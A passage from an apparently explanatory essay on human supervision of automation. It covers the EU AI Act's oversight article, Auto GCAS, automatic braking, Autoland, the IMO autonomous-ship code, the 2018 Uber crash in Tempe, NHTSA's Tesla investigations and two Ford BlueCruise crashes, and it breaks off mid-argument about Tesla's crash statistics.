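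Partial automation can also cause errors. When the 747 pilots abandoned a landing and steered by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust on, they strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions. With both systems off, they did so on only two. Casner told Science 2.0 that designers seem to be "using humans as safety nets for computers", when they should combine the strengths of both. The experiments support his criticism more strongly than they support any particular way of sharing control.

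### A law that relies on human oversight

Despite this record, lawmakers often require human supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

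These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

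Article 14 will have little direct effect on the vehicles discussed here. The Act leaves cars, civil aircraft and marine equipment under their existing safety laws, and the European Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A carmaker will therefore not have to show that its driver-assistance system complies with Article 14.

Where it does apply, the article relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias, which is a weak remedy because instructions did not prevent the bias in experiments. The power to override or stop a system helps only someone who realises in time that they should use it, and the drivers on Victor's test track did not. The requirement for two people is stronger if they work separately, but the second may relax because the first has already checked. The article also sets no minimum share of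 errors that an overseer must catch.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He thought it worse that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and shifts the blame for its errors onto the person overseeing it. He proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

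Most of the drivers on the test track avoided the object, so the experiments do not show that people are useless as overseers. Green's demand for evidence is still justified, because the results vary so much with the task that it is unsafe to assume in advance how often people will catch a problem, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

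## Systems that act when the operator does not

The people in those experiments had to correct a machine. Several systems now in service reverse these roles. A person is in control, and a machine takes over briefly if the person fails to act. Nobody checks the machine's decision before it takes effect, so these systems are a limited form of unsupervised automation. Their record is better evidence about the danger of such automation than accidents in which a supervisor looked away.

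### Fighter aircraft that pull up on their own

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness, and that pilots may also become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

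The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to keep aircraft from flying into the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it takes the aircraft's position from GPS and scans a digital map of the terrain around the current and predicted path. It calculates whether a recovery would still clear the ground, and waits until the last moment when a recovery is possible. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

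The system must not interfere with normal flying, because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units, lists activating only when necessary ahead of preventing collisions in its requirements. Pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

An automatic recovery can begin later than a warning would have to, because it doesn't need to allow for a pilot's reaction time. While pulling out of a dive, an aircraft loses a height of roughly:

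*h* = *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / *a*

Here *v* is the speed, *γ* is the angle of the dive and *a* is the acceleration that bends the path upward. At 450 knots in a 30-degree dive, with an acceleration of four times gravity, the aircraft loses about 600 feet while pulling out. It drops 380 feet in every second before the pull begins. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react must therefore sound at about 1,360 feet. A pilot who intends to pull out at 1,000 feet would hear it on every attack run and might learn to ignore it. The automatic system could wait until about 600 feet, when hardly any pilot would still be diving on purpose. A real system must start somewhat higher, because the aircraft needs time to roll upright and build up the pull.

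Older ground-collision systems only warned the pilot, which cannot help a pilot who is unconscious. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes how a trainee from an allied air force passed out during a hard manoeuvre in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft's automatic system, Auto GCAS, rolled it upright, and the trainee survived. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) calls this the system's fourth confirmed save.

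The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. The first pilot was diving to fire at a ground target. Lockheed Martin now credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

This count of saves is more convincing than the count for airliner crews with iced probes, because Auto GCAS acts only when almost no time remains. A conscious pilot might still have pulled up a fraction of a second later, but the unconscious trainee would not have.

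The count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that weren't needed, so it can't be used to work out a success rate. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes into terrain. If so, it would prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths, but this is the developer's own estimate. In one series of flight tests, the system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours, or about one every five minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. When testers met the trainee in 2016, they were still checking fixes for problems found in service.

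The system depends on its data, so it can't avoid a new mast that is missing from its map. It also can't save an aircraft that no longer has the speed or height to recover. But its task is easier than that of TCAS in one respect, because the ground doesn't move.

### Warnings and automatic brakes in cars

Cars allow a more direct comparison between warning a person and acting for them. Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver has not. In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, estimated that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27 per cent, and warnings combined with automatic braking by 50 per cent.

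For every 100 crashes that cars would have had with neither warnings nor automatic braking, they had 73 with warnings alone and 50 with both. Automatic braking therefore appeared to prevent almost a third of the crashes that warnings alone did not. The comparison isn't perfect, because the cars with automatic braking may also have had better sensors or more careful owners.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the American government share data, has produced newer evidence. Its first study, in 2022, also found that warning and braking together cut rear-end crashes by about half, according to CollisionWeek's *Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce Front-to-Rear Crashes* (2022). MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes the follow-up, which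 combined equipment records with police reports on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes.

| Vehicles in the follow-up study | Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AEB, all model years | Rear-end | 49% |
| AEB, model years 2015–2017 | Rear-end | 46% |
| AEB, model years 2021–2023 | Rear-end | 52% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Single-vehicle frontal crash with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle | 9% |

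These figures, from MITRE (2025), describe real drivers on public roads, so they already include any extra crashes caused by drivers paying less attention because they expect the car to brake. Automatic braking evidently prevents many more rear-end crashes than any such complacency causes. MITRE also reports that a later PARTS analysis found up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

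The small reduction for pedestrians and cyclists suggests that success depends heavily on what the machine has to recognise. The back of a car is large, has a familiar shape and usually moves in the same direction as the car behind. A pedestrian is smaller, may be hard to see at night and can step into the road at the last moment.

### False braking and the American rule

A backup system can also cause harm by acting when there is no danger. In May 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the investigation is still open, and that truckers have also described braking triggered by overpass shadows or guardrails on bends.

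Eighteen complaints do not give a rate, and heavy trucks differ from cars. A comparable figure for cars would be useful because a vehicle that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. A study that counts only crashes in which the equipped car hits the vehicle ahead would miss these crashes.

False braking is harder to avoid at higher speeds. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 31 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph. To avoid a stationary obstacle, it must start braking 0.9 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at the lower speed and 1.7 seconds before at the higher one. With 1.7 seconds left, an attentive driver might still be planning to steer around the obstacle, so the system has to brake when it is less clear that the driver has failed to react.

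This problem is central to a dispute over a rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They would also have to brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

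The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025 to block the automatic emergency braking rule. It considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and says the standard would make cars brake unpredictably (Reuters, carried in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency cited tests of 2025 models in which the systems had trouble at high speed and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary (CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026).

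The 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposed two-year delay. The delay would have less effect on how many cars have the system than on how well it must perform, since 20 manufacturers had already fitted it to at least 95 per cent of their new vehicles by the end of 2023. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal also includes a test of whether the system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. Bainbridge raised the same problem in 1983, when she asked who would notice that an alarm had stopped working.

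### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland can fly the rest of a journey, whereas automatic braking acts for a few seconds. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed it to take over small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can activate by itself. It searches for a suitable airport within range, based on factors such as runway length, weather, terrain and fuel. NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport* describes how it takes full control of the aircraft and sends air traffic controllers its route and planned landing. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway.

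More than 1,700 aircraft carry Autoland, according to King Air Magazine, but it was not used in a real emergency until 20 December 2025. That day, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

When Garmin Autoland landed a King Air, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they had decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that they were confused at first, then chose to monitor Autoland because the flying conditions were complex. These accounts contradict AVweb's earlier *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*,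 which reported that the pilot had become incapacitated.

The landing was therefore supervised automation, with two qualified people ready to take over. It shows that the machine could complete the flight in a real emergency, but not what would have happened if it had made a mistake that nobody could correct. The pilots' decision was still sensible. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, and people affected by it may not notice, so the pilots could not be sure they would fly better than the machine. The automatic trigger was also useful because it didn't depend on the pilots recognising that they needed help.

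### Why an imperfect backup can still help

These systems work in different vehicles, but each has a limited task that ends in a fairly safe state.

| System | When it acts | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A recovery is about to become impossible | Rolls upright and pulls up | The aircraft is clear of the ground and the pilot has control |
| Automatic emergency braking | A collision is close and the driver hasn't braked enough | Brakes | The car has slowed or stopped |
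| Autoland | Somebody presses the button or the system detects an emergency | Flies to an airport and lands | The aircraft has stopped on a runway |

A limited task is not enough to make automatic action safe. MCAS also had a limited task, but a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and it kept pushing the nose down without ever reaching a safe end state. Designers also have to make false activations rare. Auto GCAS's designers clearly tried to do this, although too little data has been published to compare the false-activation rates of these systems.

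A backup can help even if it often fails, because it acts only after the person has failed. Suppose a driver has to brake for traffic 10,000 times a year and fails once in ten years, causing a crash. If automatic braking prevents half of these crashes, the driver has one every 20 years instead of one every ten. If the machine did all the braking and nobody could step in, the car would crash ten times a year even if the machine failed only once in 1,000 times.

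The 49 per cent reduction in rear-end crashes is an excellent result for a backup, but it doesn't show whether a machine could safely do all the braking. Automatic braking operates mainly in emergencies, which are harder than ordinary traffic, and engineers delay it so that it doesn't interfere with the driver. A machine designed to drive continuously could brake earlier and more gently.

The results are stronger evidence against the claim that an unsupervised machine is as deadly as an inattentive person. An F-16 with an unconscious pilot is safer if the machine acts, and so is a car whose driver hasn't noticed that traffic has stopped. In these emergencies nobody can supervise the machine in time, yet it prevents many of the accidents that the person would have had.

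Continuous control is harder because the machine has to handle every situation, including some its designers did not foresee. Of the three systems, Autoland comes closest to continuous control because it has to fly a route, descend and land. But it announces an emergency, so controllers can move other aircraft out of its way. If machines controlled every flight, controllers could not give them all this priority.

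### Ships that navigate themselves

Regulators have begun to write rules for machines that stay in control of a ship throughout a voyage. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS). The code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions and is meant to hold them to the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

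The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), keeps people responsible for the ship. Each ship should have a human master, who may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. Remote operators should meet at least the international qualification standards for seafarers in the same role and also be trained in remote operation. They should be able to interpret what the system reports, check its decisions and override it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

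The code also states that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. Experiments give little reason to assume they will be. The code addresses part of the problem by stating that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, and that watch duties should keep them attentive. But it doesn't specify how much time is ample or how to measure attentiveness. A national authority has to settle these questions when it approves each ship.

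One operator may also have to deal with several ships. Suppose that each ship needs an operator's full attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With five ships, at least two would need it at once about 2 per cent of the time, and with ten ships about 9 per cent. The chance could be higher in practice, because fog or heavy traffic may affect several ships together. The code does not set a maximum number of ships per operator. It says that each ship should have its own document on minimum crewing, and that the authority may need to review its approval if a centre adds a second ship.

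The code's provisions for failure rely less on the operator's attention. A ship should have at least one fallback state, a planned condition that it enters when it can no longer operate within its limits, for instance because it has lost contact with the centre. This state should avoid harm to people and other ships, and should not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the dangers involved, a ship may need several independent fallback states. It should also be possible to drop the anchor remotely or automatically in an emergency.

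Stopping at sea can be unsafe because other ships can hit a stationary vessel, as the Solong hit an anchored tanker. A fallback state therefore has to suit the place and the traffic. But it lets a ship respond when the supervisor fails or cannot be reached, and the Solong had no such fallback.

The IMO also tries to limit alarms, because officers silence them when there are too many. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and the alert should explain the consequences well enough for the operator to decide what to do. Every ship under the code should also carry a voyage data recorder, which the Verity lacked.

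Japan has gone further than most countries in putting such ships into service. The Nippon Foundation, a private charity, finances MEGURI2040, a project that tested six vessels in early 2022. In one trial, a consortium that included the Japanese shipping company NYK sailed the container ship Suzaku about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay with an autonomous navigation system linked to a centre on shore (NYK, 2022).

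Four more ships had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels by 25 March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026). The passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto passed first, in December 2025, followed by two container ships and a ship that carries vehicles and trailers. One of the container ships, the 135-metre Genbu, has sailed a regular route between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January (The Nippon Foundation, *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships*, 2026).

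The project calls their navigation equivalent to Level 4 for cars, meaning that the ship can partly operate without human intervention in certain areas or conditions (NYK, 2026). The ships still have people on board. According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the ferry's operator plans to make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew is more familiar with them. In a demonstration, the ferry detected a ship ahead and changed its route by itself.

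Certification and regular voyages are progress, but the project has not published intervention or failure rates that would allow a comparison with conventional ships. The operators would need to report how many hours the system navigated, how often someone overrode it and how many of those interventions prevented an accident. Without these figures, a long run without a collision would be hard to interpret, because an attentive crew could have corrected the system's errors.

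## Cars with a supervising driver

Japan's autonomous ships still sail with professional crews who can correct the navigation system. Millions of drivers of partially automated cars have a similar job but no special training for it. Uber's test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in 2018, were an intermediate case because the company trained and paid people to supervise them.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

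On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman at 39 mph on a test route in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber wanted the system to drive without supervision eventually, but during tests an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

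| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet away; the system classes her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
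| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system holds back braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gradually | |
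| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the system failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's past movement and the usual behaviour of that type of object, but discarded the past movement whenever the classification changed. It therefore treated her either as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane, and neither prediction put her in front of the car. Uber had also not programmed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

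Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When a hazard required very hard braking, the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the second began. If braking within its limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the system would brake. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

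Removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved little, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the system detected the emergency. If it had started braking then, within that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If braking had instead reached the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared immediately, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph by a simple calculation.

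The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have prevented the collision or reduced its speed. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a separate track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that a standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together.

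That left the operator as the last safeguard. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the operator and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She had put her phone there, and it streamed a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Drivers in experiments take over in about 2.7 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would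 probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. The company should have seen from this that training and a written rule were not keeping its operators attentive.

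### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

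In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator helps protect the reputations of the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the crew of Air France 447.

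The Tempe case only partly fits Elish's argument. Uber designed the car so that safety depended on the operator, then removed her colleague and rarely checked on her, yet the operator was the only one convicted. But she had a real chance to prevent the death and gave it up by looking at her phone. Elish's claim is stronger for the crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed, who were trying to control aircraft that kept counteracting their inputs. Courts also do not always blame the nearest person, since the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus.

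The pattern could still affect safety, because a company that expects its supervisors to take the blame has less reason to find out whether they can do the job.

### What American regulators found about Tesla

Tesla sells two forms of partial automation. Autopilot steers and controls speed. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. The driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any time.

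NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at accident scenes. It examined 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023, according to InsideEVs. In its breakdown, NHTSA excluded 165 crashes in which another vehicle was at fault, 131 that it could not classify, and 81 that were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully engaged. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

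Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that 13 of the investigated crashes were fatal. NHTSA attributed these accidents to driver misuse, but also criticised Tesla for not adequately checking that drivers were engaged. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Because these figures are crash counts rather than rates, they cannot show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

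In December 2023, before NHTSA closed the investigation, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles for a software update that added alerts and checks to encourage drivers to pay attention. NHTSA opened a new investigation in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked, and does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Crashes of the original kind have continued. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that on 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that it was on. One crash does not show that the recall failed, because even a recall that prevented half of these crashes would leave the other half. To judge the recall, we would need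 to compare crashes per mile of Autopilot use before and after the update.

NHTSA has also investigated other problems with Tesla's systems.

| Subject | Vehicles covered | Reported events | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in glare, dust and other poor visibility | About 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one fatal | Raised to an engineering analysis in March 2026 |
| FSD running red lights and breaking other traffic rules | About 2.88 million | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation opened in October 2025 |
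| Sudden braking with no obstacle ahead | | Complaints about braking at higher speeds | Closed |

Digital Trends describes the first of these, which concerns whether the system detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver. A report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, carried in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), gives the details of the second. NHTSA closed the investigation into sudden braking because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

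NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Evidence that a car had the system, or even that it was on earlier in the trip, therefore does not establish whether the driver or the system was controlling the car when it crashed.

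### How cars check that the driver is watching

Most of the dispute over Autopilot concerned how the car monitors its driver. The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel, and the car gives a warning if the sensor detects none for a set time. In Ford's hands-required mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels almost 470 metres in that time.

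Steering wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. A driver can keep one hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver with a light grip may apply too little torque for the sensor to register. Like the watch alarm on a ship's bridge, the sensor detects a physical action that an inattentive person can also perform.

Drivers soon learn how little the system requires of them. Before a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been engaged for 37 minutes but had detected the driver's torque on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites that case and a recent study of everyday driving, in which drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. Some drivers may start treating the warning as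 a routine request to touch the wheel. A weight attached to the wheel can satisfy some systems, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) now tests for this.

The newer method of monitoring drivers uses a camera to track their head and eyes. This measures something closer to attention, but its usefulness depends on the rules the manufacturer sets. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways while a camera on the steering column monitors them. The table compares the BlueCruise version in two cars that crashed in 2024 with the current requirements of Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars.

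| | BlueCruise in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Must detect a total of 10 seconds away within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Can register as looking at the road | Must detect phone use |

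Under Ford's rule, a driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without receiving an alert. A driver following directions on a screen may unintentionally fall into a milder version of this pattern.

If a driver ignores an alert, Ford's BlueCruise adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally slows or stops the car. Slowing or stopping provides a limited fallback when the driver remains visibly unresponsive. But the Ford camera system that monitored gaze was not designed to detect drowsiness or intoxication. No camera can detect whether a driver looking at an obstacle has understood that the car will not avoid it, which was the problem for the drivers on Victor's test track.

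Better automation can also make monitoring harder. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did more unrelated activities when using partial automation than when driving manually. They did considerably more of them with one manufacturer's later system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, 12 to 52 per cent were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving, depending on the make. Those who were more comfortable reported doing more unrelated activities.

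One alternative is to leave some of the steering to the driver. Some systems let the driver adjust the car's position in the lane without switching off the automation. The car then holds its lane less precisely, but research suggests that drivers stay more involved. BlueCruise also allows such adjustments, but neither driver in the crashes below was making them. A design that depends on hands on the wheel also helps little when the manufacturer markets the system as hands-free.

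### Two BlueCruise crashes in 2024

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit, died.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, the camera recorded where he was looking.

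| Direction of gaze | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second while the car covered about 167 metres. Each glance was long enough to reset the timer, and the system classed him as attentive. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, when he looked away for longer. The NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The alerts evidently made him look up but did not keep his attention on the road.

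The car did not brake or steer. Ford had designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not specifically state this. Ford told investigators that it would not expect automatic emergency braking of that generation to respond to a stationary vehicle under such conditions, including high speed and darkness.

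For this hazard, the driver was effectively the only safety layer, as the captain was on the Solong. A driver could have months of smooth driving in normal traffic without learning this, because the car slows for moving vehicles every day. The Honda was avoidable, because another driver had changed lanes around it moments earlier.

The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit and pushed it into a second car. The drivers of both stationary cars died. Alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, cannabis may have made the impairment worse, and the driver was probably using a phone. Newsday reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case was still pending.

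In the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her as looking through the windscreen. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. The system consistently classed him as looking at the road. The camera was mounted too low to detect anything between the wheel and the windscreen, so the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held there.

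BlueCruise also allowed her to drive 72 mph where the limit was 45 mph. A feature that adjusts the speed to the posted limit was optional, and even with it on, a driver could choose to go up to 20 mph over the limit. A car needs about two and a half times the braking distance at 72 mph as at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that at the lower speed, the collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or lessen the crash.

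In both cases the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, linked it to overreliance on automation, and listed limits of Ford's system as contributing factors. We can't tell whether either crash would have happened in an ordinary car, since drunk drivers and drivers who look at screens also hit stationary vehicles without automation. But when an ordinary car drifts out of its lane, a distracted driver has a reason to look up, and BlueCruise removes that reason by keeping the car centred.

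IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. The NTSB also considered BlueCruise's combination of camera monitoring and restriction to mapped roads an improvement on earlier systems. An unusually careless design therefore does not fully explain the crashes.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the automation is steering. The United States has no such requirement. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that can detect repeated short glances and tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road, and asked Ford to make similar changes. The NTSB also wants BlueCruise to work only when automatic emergency braking is on. Drivers of the 2022 cars could switch the braking off, though neither driver in these crashes had done so.

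### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Individual crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. Tesla uses its crash totals to argue that Autopilot makes driving much safer. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.29 million miles driven in Teslas without it. It gave the American average as one for every 670,000 miles. On these figures, Teslas using Autopilot look more than ten times as safe as the average car.

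Much of that difference arises because Tesla counts only crashes that trigger an airbag or another active restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, while the national average covers crashes reported to the police. NHTSA has found that airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. If we count only that share, the average becomes one crash for every 3.7 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage shrinks from more than tenfold to about twofold. This rough correction would also make Teslas without Autopilot look almost three times as dangerous as the average car, which is hard to believe and suggests that the two definitions still don't match.

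Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars are more likely to have automatic braking and other safety equipment. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot in use removes most of this difference, but not the difference in road type. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile because they have no junctions or oncoming traffic.

Suppose, using invented figures, that cars crash once every million miles on ordinary roads and once every four million miles on motorways, and that automation changes neither rate.

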